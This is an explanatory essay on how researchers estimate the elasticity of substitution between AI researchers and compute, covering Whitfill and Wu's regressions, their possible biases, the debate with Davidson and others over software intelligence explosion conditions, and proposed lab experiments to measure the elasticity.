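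These guesses are inconsistent if Anthropic minimises its costs. With a Cobb-Douglas function, they give exponents of about 0.58 for researchers and 0.24 for compute. A cost-minimising lab splits its budget in proportion to the exponents, so Anthropic should have spent roughly 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. Kwa's spending ratio is 0.28, about a ninth of that. He strongly suspected that one of the study's assumptions had failed, and that σ wasn't as extreme as -0.10 or 2.58.

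The mismatch carries over to the CES function, though Kwa wasn't certain it would. The rule that links budget shares to returns holds for any smooth production function, and σ matters only for converting the effect of doubling an input into the effect of adding one percent more of it. With Kwa's guesses, the spending ratio should be about 2.2 if σ is 0.5 and 2.7 if σ is 2, so the mismatch remains large either way.

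Whitfill replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. This cuts the mismatch to 3.5 if Kwa's guesses about output also hold for OpenAI. But under the panel's assumptions, salary is only 40% of pay, and Epoch AI's later breakdown implies about $4.5 billion of R&D compute apart from final training runs. The mismatch depends heavily on which figures we use.

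| Spending on staff | Spending on research compute | Ratio | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's guess for Anthropic | Kwa's guess for Anthropic | 0.28 | 9 |
| OpenAI salaries, $0.7 billion | $1 billion | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI total pay, $1.75 billion | $1 billion | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI total pay, $1.75 billion | $4.5 billion | 0.39 | 6 |

The OpenAI rows count staff who don't do research, so the true mismatches are somewhat larger. The guesses about output are even less certain than the spending figures. If doubling the GPUs multiplied output by 1.3 instead of 1.18, the mismatch with Whitfill's figures would fall from 3.5 to 2.2. A mismatch probably exists, but nobody has measured the returns to researchers and GPUs well enough to say it is anywhere near nine.

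### When a mismatch biases the estimate

Even a ninefold mismatch would leave the slope unchanged if it had been ninefold all along. Suppose the true cost of a researcher relative to compute is τ (tau) times the panel's figure, because of hidden costs. The lab then responds to τw/r instead of w/r, and the raw-compute equation becomes

$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\sigma\ln\tau+\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

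As with errors in research compute, only changes in τ that go along with changes in w/r cause bias. If τ grows by a factor c while w/r grows by a factor a, the regression gives

$$\sigma_{measured}=\sigma\left(1+\frac{\ln c}{\ln a}\right)$$

At the growth rate inferred earlier, 1.7-fold a year, w/r would have risen about 200-fold between 2014 and 2024. The table uses this figure to show how much hidden costs could have inflated the raw-compute estimate.

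| Growth of τ over the decade | True σ if the regression gives 2.58 |
|---|---|
| none | 2.58 |
| 2-fold | 2.28 |
| 3-fold | 2.14 |
| 10-fold | 1.80 |
| 100-fold | 1.38 |
| about 4,400-fold | 1 |

Kwa's comment lists several costs and motives that could have made τ grow. Most of them would make the raw-compute estimate of σ too high, but only enormous changes would turn the result from substitutes into complements.

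**Hiring.** Kwa suggested that the main cost of a new researcher might be training and managing them, and that this would have affected OpenAI and Anthropic most since 2021, when both were growing very fast. Such a lab would like more researchers at the going wage but can't absorb them, so it spends the extra money on chips. This fits the direction of the mismatch, in which an additional researcher seems to be worth more than they cost. It would also make the estimate of σ too high, because τ would have risen in the years when w/r was highest.

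Whitfill accepted that the static choice might be misspecified for this reason and that σ would then be biased. He suggested adding lagged labor (the previous year's headcount) to the regression. This makes sense because the cost of fast growth depends on how many people were already there. But headcounts are similar from one year to the next, and the left-hand side, compute per employee, already includes this year's headcount. Last year's headcount would therefore help predict it even if hiring cost nothing. The control would also remove each firm's first year from the data unless earlier headcounts are available, which would leave DeepSeek with one observation and no influence on the slope. The published results don't include this control.

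The regression from 2020 onward gives some evidence that hiring costs did not badly distort the estimate. If they had, we would expect the later sample to give a higher σ than the full panel, but its raw-compute estimate is lower, at 1.49. The standard errors are too large for this to be conclusive.

Whitfill added that compute may get cheaper per unit as a lab buys more. Labs became much bigger customers over the period, so their true price probably fell faster than published rental rates. A discount that grew from zero to 50% would double τ and lower the corrected σ to 2.28. Whitfill said follow-up work should deal with non-linear pricing first, and that data on Nvidia's discounts for large orders would help. A chip shortage would have the opposite effect, because a lab that can't get enough GPUs at the listed rent effectively faces a higher price.

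**Partnerships.** Some labs got compute through deals with investors. Kwa gave Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic as an example. If a partner supplies chips on better terms than the market, the lab will use more of them than the rental price would suggest. These deals grew large only late in the period, so they too would raise the measured σ. But Anthropic has little weight in the slope, so Google's internal terms for DeepMind affect the estimate far more than Amazon's deal does.

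**Equity.** Kwa noted that employees receive most of their pay in equity, which had become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017. If equity grew faster than salaries, researchers became more expensive than the panel's fixed ratio of salary to total pay implies, and σ is again too high. The rise in share prices exaggerates the problem because shares cost a lab what they are worth when it grants them, and it can grant fewer as each one becomes more valuable. Even if the panel had missed a tenfold rise in pay, the corrected σ would be 1.80.

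### Changes within firms

Kwa also doubted that each firm's constant had stayed fixed, because the AI industry had changed so much since 2012. His examples include companies buying compute to earn revenue, which became a stronger motive after ChatGPT's release, and stockpiling it for when AI can automate research.

In Whitfill and Wu's theory, the revenue motive is part of the dynamic choice and shouldn't affect how a lab divides its research budget. It still affects the regression through the one-third rule, because labs choose training compute partly for commercial reasons. When a lab trains a bigger model because customers will pay for it, the panel records more experiments per researcher. This makes the raw-compute σ too high if the commercial motive grew while compute was getting cheaper. Stockpiled chips are less of a problem, because they don't appear in the panel until the lab trains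 a released model on them.

The elasticity, σ, may have changed as labs grew. Whitfill agreed with Kwa that this is a problem for the estimate, since a single slope can only give some average of σ over the decade.

In the frontier-experiments version, hidden costs bias the estimate less if the true σ is close to zero, because τ enters the equation multiplied by σ. A lab that can't replace experiments with researchers won't respond to hidden costs any more than to visible ones. But we can't tell such a lab apart from one that does respond to prices, if the panel measures those prices badly. Random errors in a price, such as wrong guesses about which chips a lab used, tend to pull its coefficient towards zero. Controlling for training compute makes this worse because it leaves less real variation in w/r. The estimate of -0.10 could therefore partly reflect poor price data.

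### More productive researchers and higher wages

So far we have treated wages as given, but labs help set them by competing for researchers. The regression uses wages to explain labs' choices, yet wages also depend on those choices, a problem economists call simultaneity. A numerical example shows how the productivity gain that Whitfill and Wu worry about could distort the regression's estimate.

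Suppose σ is 0.5, so researchers and compute are complements, and better programming tools make every researcher four times as productive. Labs bid against each other for researchers until wages have doubled, while the price of compute stays the same. If z is the productivity of a researcher, the lab now has zH units of effective labor at a price of w/z each, and the raw-compute equation becomes

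$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma)\ln z+\text{constant}$$

Compute per researcher rises by a factor of 2^0.5 × 4^0.5, or about 2.8. Only part of this rise is a response to the doubled wage, and the rest comes from each researcher having more ideas to test. If we attributed the whole rise to the wage in a regression, we would estimate σ at 1.5 and wrongly conclude that the inputs are substitutes.

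This is less of a problem over the whole panel than in the example, because most of the rise in w/r came from cheaper compute rather than higher wages. With steady growth, a true σ below 1 can produce an estimate above 1 only if z grew by more than w/r. That would require researchers to have become more than 200 times as productive in a decade, which seems far too much for a period in which, by assumption, AI did none of the research. If productivity grew more slowly than w/r, it biased the estimate towards 1, and the true raw-compute σ is above 2.58.

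The same equation covers differences in quality. If labs paid more because they were hiring better people, z is average researcher quality, and a doubling over the decade would imply a true σ of about 2.8. Whitfill acknowledged that the model ignores differences in skill and speed, and said he wanted to look at quality further. Another commenter pointed out that labs can hardly buy faster thinking on the labor market. We can therefore learn little from their spending about how well speed could replace compute.

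### Local wages as an instrument

To deal with simultaneity, Whitfill and Wu used an instrumental variable, which must move the relative price w/r for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects compute per researcher. Their instrument is the local wage for skilled labor, adjusted for exchange rates. A first regression predicts w/r from this wage, and a second estimates σ using only the predicted part of w/r.

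| | Raw-compute version | Frontier-experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, σ | 2.583 | -0.103 |
| With the instrument, σ | 2.768 | 0.126 |
| Clustered standard error, with the instrument | 0.309 | 0.384 |
| First-stage F-statistic | 124.94 | 9.88 |
| 95% interval with the instrument (calculated) | 1.8 to 3.8 | -1.1 to 1.3 |

The intervals again use a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Whitfill and Wu conclude that the instrument doesn't change their results much. The frontier-experiments estimate is now positive, as the theory requires, but the change is well within the margin of error. The estimate's interval includes 1, so this regression can't rule out that researchers and frontier experiments are substitutes.

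A valid instrument has to satisfy the exclusion restriction, which means it can affect compute per researcher only through the relative price. Whitfill and Wu argue that local wage trends are unlikely to change how a global AI company does research in the short run, except by changing what labor costs. This is reasonable about direct effects, since accountants' pay in London doesn't affect an AI company's experiments. But a local wage also violates the restriction if it moves together with something else that affects research. For example, better programming tools would raise the pay of software engineers across San Francisco and also make AI researchers more productive. The instrument would then be correlated with the productivity gains it is meant to remove.

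The F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts w/r, is high at 124.94. Whitfill and Wu attribute this to AI companies having to pay more where skilled wages are higher. But w/r moved mostly because chips got cheaper, and local wages can't explain the price of chips. The more likely reason for the strong link is that local wages and w/r both rose over time. Almost anything else that rose steadily between 2014 and 2024 would also have predicted w/r well.

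If the data follow steady trends, the instrument adds little. Hiring costs, the commercial value of large models, and the importance of experiments may all have risen over the same decade, so the instrument would be correlated with them too. The original and instrumented estimates would also both equal the growth of compute per employee divided by the growth of w/r, so we should expect them to agree whether or not the original is biased.

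The drop in the F-statistic to 9.88 fits this explanation. The frontier-experiments version controls for training compute, which also rose steeply, and removing that trend leaves much less variation for local wages to predict. The F-statistic is just under the conventional minimum of 10, which is too lenient for 27 observations from four firms. A weak instrument tends to pull the estimate towards the ordinary regression estimate, here -0.10, and makes the standard error unreliable, so the interval around 0.126 is probably too narrow.

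Exchange rates are perhaps the most useful part of the instrument. When the pound falls, a researcher in London becomes cheaper relative to chips priced in dollars, for reasons that have little to do with AI research. Removing the changes common to all firms in each year would better isolate such price shifts, but with so few firms, too little variation might remain to estimate σ. Whitfill and Wu say they are still thinking about better instruments.

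## What the estimates imply for takeoff forecasts, and the modelers' replies

Predicting whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips requires both an estimate of σ and the rest of Whitfill and Wu's model, a growth equation that describes how research effort improves algorithms. Several replies from people who model AI takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems) are about this equation rather than the regressions.

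### The conditions for an explosion

The equation is

$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}F(K_{res},L)^{\lambda}$$

Here Ȧ is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves, θ (theta) is a constant, F is research effort, and λ is the penalty for parallel work, as before. Dividing both sides by A shows that, if research effort is constant, the percentage growth of A is proportional to A^(φ-1). Percentage improvements therefore shrink over time when φ (phi) is below 1, because researchers have already found the easiest ideas, and get larger when φ is above 1.

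Whitfill and Wu then suppose that a lab develops an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher and needs c units of compute to run. With K_inf units of inference compute, the lab can run AK_inf/c copies, since better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Research labor becomes

$$L=H+\frac{AK_{inf}}{c}$$

while the number of human researchers, H, and all the compute stay fixed.

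Once the copies greatly outnumber the humans, L grows in proportion to A. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when labor rises by 1%. A 1% improvement in algorithms then raises Ȧ by φ + λs percent. If this is more than 1%, Ȧ grows faster than A, so progress accelerates. For the CES function,

$$s=\frac{(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}}{\gamma K_{res}^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}}$$

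As labor grows without limit, s approaches a value that depends on σ, which gives the three conditions in the study.

| σ | Long-run value of s | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | 1-γ | φ + (1-γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If the condition holds, A reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if Ȧ is proportional to A^1.5 and A is currently growing at a rate of 100% a year, the equation gives infinite efficiency after two years. Physical limits would prevent this, so an explosion here means growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

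With σ below 1, the condition φ > 1 would let human researchers produce an explosion without AI or additional compute, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. They consider φ + λ > 1 possible, although the evidence is mixed. A software intelligence explosion is therefore plausible if σ is 2.58 but not if it is close to zero.

Progress can accelerate for a while without meeting these long-run conditions. Modelers often combine φ and λ into the returns to research, r = λ/(1-φ), which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As long as φ is below 1, progress accelerates whenever s times r is above 1. Suppose r = 3, γ = 0.5, and AI systems already do nearly all the research. Progress then accelerates until research labor has grown 32-fold if σ = 0.83, fivefold if σ = 0.7, and twofold if σ = 0.5.

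σ could also change over time. Whitfill suggested that progress might take off while σ is above 1, then fizzle out if σ falls below 1.

### Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

Tom Davidson replied on the forum that an explosion is plausible even with σ below 1, and that this doesn't imply humans could produce one alone. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers but not more experiments. Davidson pointed out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. He had made the same argument in Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, where he said it undermines the whole bottleneck objection, which assumes that an essential input stays fixed.

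If A multiplies both kinds of compute, and the human contribution is negligible, the growth equation becomes

$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}F\!\left(AK_{res},\frac{AK_{inf}}{c}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output at any σ. We can therefore take A outside the function, which makes Ȧ proportional to A^(φ+λ). An explosion happens when φ + λ > 1, whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Davidson left out λ, which is the same as setting it to 1, so his condition is φ > 0. Humans alone still couldn't produce an explosion, because better algorithms would let them run more experiments without adding researchers, and with σ below 1 the fixed number of researchers would limit progress.

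Whitfill agreed, assuming that the same algorithmic progress helps both inference and experiments. This exchange also led to the algorithm-adjusted re-estimate of σ. The preprint acknowledges the forum's commenters but keeps the original three conditions.

Another commenter doubted that experiments and AI researchers would become cheaper at the same rate, since experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers run on inference. Davidson answered with a model that has two technologies. A_exp is the efficiency of experiments and A_cog is the efficiency of running AI researchers:

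$$\dot A_{exp}=\theta A_{exp}^{\phi_{exp}}F^{\lambda},\qquad \dot A_{cog}=\theta A_{cog}^{\phi_{cog}}F^{\lambda}$$

Both technologies depend on the same research effort, F(A_exp K_res, A_cog K_inf). Whitfill worked out the condition under which the efficiency of AI researchers explodes, assuming that θ and λ are the same for both technologies. With σ below 1, the technology that improves more slowly limits research effort, so both have to meet the condition. With σ above 1, the faster one determines research effort and so speeds up the other too. The table assumes that both values of φ are below 1.

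| φ + λ for AI researchers | φ + λ for experiments | σ below 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Explosion | Explosion |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | No explosion | Explosion |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | No explosion | Explosion |
| Below 1 | Below 1 | No explosion | No explosion |

The value of σ matters only in the middle two rows. Whitfill said this result changed his view, because σ had seemed to decide whether an explosion was plausible.

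Some evidence suggests that the two technologies have improved at similar speeds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science benchmark fell 3.2-fold a year, and the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance about 2.7-fold. The inference estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Even if past growth was similar, the two values of φ could be on opposite sides of the threshold.

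Davidson's argument doesn't work in the frontier-experiments version, where A cancels, unless the lab freezes the frontier by training models of the same capability with less and less compute. But then the explosion is in how efficiently the lab can run AI of a given capability. Davidson accepted this, and suggested that a lab could freeze the frontier for a while and then use its enormous AI workforce to develop superintelligence, or use its much more efficient algorithms to train models with far more compute. A defender of the frontier-experiments version could answer that the bottleneck would return at that point, because more capable models would again need larger experiments.

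In Forethought's article, Davidson argued that frontier experiments are not a strict bottleneck, because algorithmic progress did not slow over ten years in which near-frontier experiments became scarcer. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, where fewer experiments would have meant less research effort. It is weaker evidence against a moderately low σ, because the number of researchers rose over the same years. At σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, ten times the labor with a fifth fewer experiments would still raise research effort by about half.

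### Faster and more capable researchers

The growth equation counts AI researchers, but AI systems might also think faster or better than people. One commenter argued that faster or better thinking could replace compute even if more researchers couldn't. Forethought's article cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

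If better researchers are equivalent to more researchers, this answer puts a lower limit on σ. With γ = 0.5, σ must be at least about 0.72 for the ceiling on research effort to reach 6, and higher if λ is below 1. Anyone who accepts both the survey and a σ near zero must therefore treat better researchers as different from more researchers. The survey collected only eight people's guesses, but they concern the kind of improvement that an intelligence explosion would involve.

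Ho and Whitfill, in their article on the need for experiments, note that forecasts could shift either way. Intelligence might be so valuable in research that the returns are much higher than estimates based on the number of researchers suggest. But if we measure progress by how intelligent AI systems are, rather than how efficiently they run, past progress was probably slower, which lowers the estimated returns.

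AI systems may also be unable to do some of the tasks. Whitfill gave an example in which human and AI work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and AI does a share *a* of the tasks. With σ above 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 then becomes φ + *a*λ > 1. If r is 2, an explosion would require AI to do more than half of the tasks.

A later forum post on AI research with constant compute proposed a more flexible way to model these improvements. In notation that matches Whitfill and Wu's, its equation is

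$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}\left(A^{\kappa}K\right)^{m}\left(A^{\delta}L\right)^{\lambda}$$

The exponent κ (kappa) measures how strongly better algorithms increase effective compute, and δ (delta) measures how strongly they increase the effectiveness of AI researchers, which can include their skill. The exponent m measures how strongly progress depends on compute. If physical compute and the number of AI researchers stay constant, progress explodes when φ + κm + δλ is above 1. According to the post, δ is probably the most important unknown, because nobody can measure it yet and no other field offers a precedent.

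The post also objects that the debate about σ concerns a static formula, the CES function, which describes how inputs combine at one moment. An explosion depends instead on how accumulated ideas improve those inputs over time. This objection is fair for arguments that rely only on the ceiling, but Whitfill and Wu already put their CES function inside a growth equation, which the post acknowledges is possible. The alternative multiplies powers of compute and labor, which makes it a Cobb-Douglas function with σ equal to 1, so it leaves out the possibility that compute becomes a hard limit.

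### Using the CES function far outside the data

Davidson had broader doubts about the CES function. In Forethought's article, he wrote that economists use it mainly for its convenient theoretical properties and that, as far as he knew, little empirical evidence supported its exact form. He gave a deliberately extreme example, which he thought came from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Infinitely many AI researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, simulating experiments without any research compute. This would be hopelessly impractical, but it means a ceiling can't literally hold in the limit.

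His more practical argument is that labs could improve AI by several routes. They might extrapolate from small experiments, write better software around existing models, or use models to generate training data for their successors. Each route could have its own σ, and a lab with abundant labor would choose the one that needs the least compute. A σ estimated from how labs work now would then be too low for a period when labor is abundant.

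The extrapolation objection applies differently to Whitfill and Wu than to the manufacturing studies. At the growth rates inferred from their regressions, compute per employee rose about a millionfold in a decade. A millionfold increase in labor with fixed compute would return that ratio to roughly its 2014 level, so the data cover the relevant range in the raw-compute version. However, researchers in 2014 worked on small models and had different ideas to test. In the frontier-experiments version, experiments per researcher fell only about 60-fold over the decade if headcounts grew by 50% a year. The 900-fold increase in labor that Forethought asked researchers to imagine would be far outside that range.

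Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined it as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He called these probabilities very tentative, and he gave them before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates.

### Returns to research when compute is fixed

Ho and Whitfill avoided choosing between 2.58 and -0.10 by using σ = 1 as a baseline. They first estimated r from past progress. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a constant rate, r is that rate divided by the growth of research inputs:

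$$r=\frac{g_A}{S\,g_K+(1-S)\,g_L}$$

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, compute and labor, in natural logarithms, and S is compute's share of research spending. For OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, they used growth rates of 1.3 for compute (3.7-fold a year), 0.85 for labor (2.3-fold) and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency (threefold). They guessed that S was between 0.59 and 0.75, and their central value of 0.67 gives r = 0.96.

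They also made estimates that measure research inputs by the number of published papers. These have the advantage of including work outside the labs, but papers are a poor measure of the compute and labor behind a model.

If σ = 1 and experimental compute is fixed, the returns r are multiplied by labor's share, 1-S, so an explosion requires (1-S)r to be above 1. If compute's share S is two thirds, the returns fall to a third of r.

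| Estimate by Ho and Whitfill | r (90% interval) | After the cut for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, from papers | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.63 |
| Computer vision, from papers | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.42 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 (calculated) | 0.32 |

After the cut, all the central estimates are well below 1, and only the very top of the language-model range, 1.07, would still allow an explosion. The compute share looks reasonable given later data. In 2024, OpenAI spent an estimated $4.5 billion on R&D compute, excluding final runs, and $1.75 billion on total pay. These figures imply a compute share of 72%, which would make the cut slightly larger.

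Davidson points out that better algorithms let labs run experiments with less compute, but this doesn't change the result. Past algorithmic progress already had this effect, so at σ = 1 any φ estimated from past data includes it. We can count the effect separately by adding g_A to the growth of compute. The threshold for r then falls from 3 to 1, but the OpenAI estimate of r also falls, from 0.96 to 0.58. Either way, algorithms would have had to improve more than 30-fold a year at these input growth rates to meet the condition. The calculation is exact only at σ = 1, but it suggests that φ + λ > 1 is hard to meet even when σ no longer matters.

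The inputs to the calculation are uncertain. Labs benefit from outside research, especially academic work, which Ho and Whitfill think has grown more slowly than research at the labs, so including it would raise r. Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report tenfold progress a year for all training methods together. Using that estimate would raise the r calculated from OpenAI's inputs to 2.0, or 0.67 after the cut, which is still below the threshold but much closer to it.

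### Measuring how much better AI speeds up research

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much research effort currently rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labor or compute if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

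The first term is the returns to research, where g_R is the growth of research effort. The middle term, ε_R,C, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The last term, ε_C,A, measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms.

They set the returns to 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have all roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, so a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about 7 points to the ECI. The middle term therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%, the level at which each extra point adds enough research effort to produce the next one.

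Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models to see whether AI is near this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly 12-fold gain.

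The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labor is only part of research. If labor accounts for a third of research spending, a fourfold gain in labor productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

But the threshold could also be too high. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%. So the conclusion that AI isn't yet accelerating its own progress in a self-sustaining way depends on a growth rate that researchers still dispute. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising. In a note about the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

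They also suggest calculating the middle term by multiplying the share of a lab's research budget spent on running AI researchers by an exponent, which older data put at 0.15 to 0.3. For the term to reach 15%, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on AI labor, and at the bottom of the exponent's range even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. Nobody outside the labs knows the current share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

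The elasticity of substitution, σ, matters again for how long an acceleration could last. With γ = 0.5, 1% more labor initially raises research effort by 0.5%. After a 900-fold increase in labor, another 1% adds 0.2% if σ is 0.83, only 0.05% if σ is 0.7, and almost 1% if σ is 2. A measurement from a lab today could therefore show a strong feedback loop that would soon weaken for lack of experiments, or a weak one that would get stronger. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings on σ inconclusive, so this part of the forecast remains open.

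Compute may not stay fixed either. More capable AI raises economic output or a lab's revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips go into experiments, training and AI labor. Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors developed a general theory of such feedback loops in an April 2026 working paper, and Cunningham and colleagues use it to extend their own model. The extra feedback through chips can produce an acceleration even when better algorithms alone would not. With a low σ, progress would then depend on how fast companies can build chips and data centers. Building them is slower than copying software, but it doesn't impose a permanent ceiling on progress.

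### A model without experiments

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only the inference compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experimental compute. In this model, AI progress feeds back into research through capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and through efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both.

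In this model, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, so it determines how much the tasks that still need humans hold back the rest. The central value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. The modelers quote both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates but use only the lower one, to extend the range for σ down to zero. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, since Whitfill and Wu measured substitution between researchers and experiments rather than between tasks.

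At the paper's central values, the return for capability is about 1.35/(1-σ), which is 3.45 at σ = 0.61 and still above 1 at σ = 0. The return for efficiency doesn't depend on σ and is only 1.07. In simulations that vary all the inputs, an explosion occurs in 49% of cases. Learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, while learning how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45%.

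The model has no experiments that could become a bottleneck, so the 2% doesn't mean that Whitfill and Wu's question is unimportant. Leaving out experiments also affects the efficiency result, which divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by research labor growth of 0.86 to get a return of about 1.07. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 for input growth, which also counts experimental compute, the return falls to 0.8. If experimental compute stayed fixed during the explosion, σ between researchers and experiments would determine how much further the return fell.

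## Designing a study that could measure the elasticity better

An experiment would avoid many of the problems with estimating σ from prices, because the experimenters would decide how much labor and compute each team gets. They wouldn't have to assume that labs buy the cheapest mix of inputs, or guess what labs pay for chips. Random assignment would also stop promising ideas from attracting extra compute and making compute look more productive than it is.

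Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomly vary how much research labor and experimental compute each team gets. This would be expensive, so they suggest that a lab could instead run the experiment with AI labor in place of human labor, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with more researchers, more compute, or both.

Ho and Whitfill earlier proposed randomizing only researchers' compute budgets. This would show how much compute limits researchers now, but σ would be hard to estimate from the results. Suppose halving a team's compute cuts its research effort by a third. The CES function gives this result if σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, but also if σ = 1 and γ = 0.58. To tell these cases apart, the experiment has to vary labor as well, or vary compute over a very wide range.

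### Asking research managers

In the survey, managers would estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers (A), twice the compute (B), and twice as much of both (C). Three answers are enough to calculate all three unknowns in the model of research effort. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so C = 2^λ, which gives the penalty for parallel work, λ. We can then find σ from

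$$A^{q}+B^{q}=1+C^{q},\qquad q=\frac{\rho}{\lambda}$$

and either A or B gives γ. (The equation always holds at q = 0, but that is the relevant solution only when σ = 1.) There is also a shortcut that works at any γ. Researchers and compute are complements if A times B is less than C, and substitutes if it is more.

Thomas Kwa's guesses about Anthropic show how precise the answers would have to be. He put A at 1.5 and B at 1.18, which multiply to 1.77.

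| C, the effect of doubling both | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 1.77 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 2.3 |

A manager who isn't sure whether doubling everything would speed up research by 70% or 100% can't tell us whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Asking about tenfold increases would help, because the differences would be larger. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, C would be 10, and A times B would be 3.3 at σ = 0.5, 10 at σ = 1 and 21 at σ = 2.58. But few managers have seen their resources grow tenfold while everything else stayed the same, so their answers would be more speculative.

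### How many teams an experiment needs

Small changes in resources cause the same problem in an experiment. The table shows research effort when labor grows and compute stays fixed, with γ = 0.5.

| σ | Twice the labor | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

Doubling labor could reveal very strong complements, but it barely separates σ = 1 from σ = 2.58. An approximation for moderate changes shows why. If labor grows by a factor m,

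$$\ln F\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\ln m+\tfrac{\rho}{8}(\ln m)^2$$

The first term is the same for every σ, so only the second term helps estimate σ. The second term is the squared term that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for computer vision. It is 11 times as large for a tenfold increase in labor as for a doubling.

For example, suppose a lab divides its teams into four equal groups. One gets the usual resources, one gets more labor, one gets more compute, and one gets more of both. Suppose also that the log of results has a standard deviation of 0.5 among teams with the same resources, which is a factor of about 1.6. The next table gives the total number of teams needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing σ from 1 at the 5% significance level, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

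| True σ | Teams needed if "more" means twice | Teams needed if "more" means 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 110 | about 8 |
| 0.5 | about 2,300 | about 28 |
| 2.58 | about 5,900 | about 56 |

A lab couldn't run an experiment with thousands of teams, but it might be able to run one with 56. It wouldn't need to find ten times as many researchers, because cutting a team's compute to a tenth gives the same information about σ. In the CES function, a team with a tenth of the compute produces exactly a tenth of what it would produce with full compute and ten times the labor. The lab can use the freed chips elsewhere during the experiment.

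A short experiment of this kind would probably underestimate σ, because teams used to plenty of chips need time to find methods that work well with fewer. A whole lab may also have a higher σ than its teams, since it can move chips to the projects that need them most. Oberfield and Raval similarly found a higher elasticity for the manufacturing sector than for single plants.

The lab would also have to cap each team's total compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Because total compute hardly changed, we can learn little from this natural experiment about how well researchers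 manage with less, even though OpenAI imposed the restriction for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

### Experiments with AI researchers

AI labor is much easier to vary by a factor of 10 or 100 than human labor. An AI system can also attempt the same problem many times without remembering its earlier attempts, which a human team can't do.

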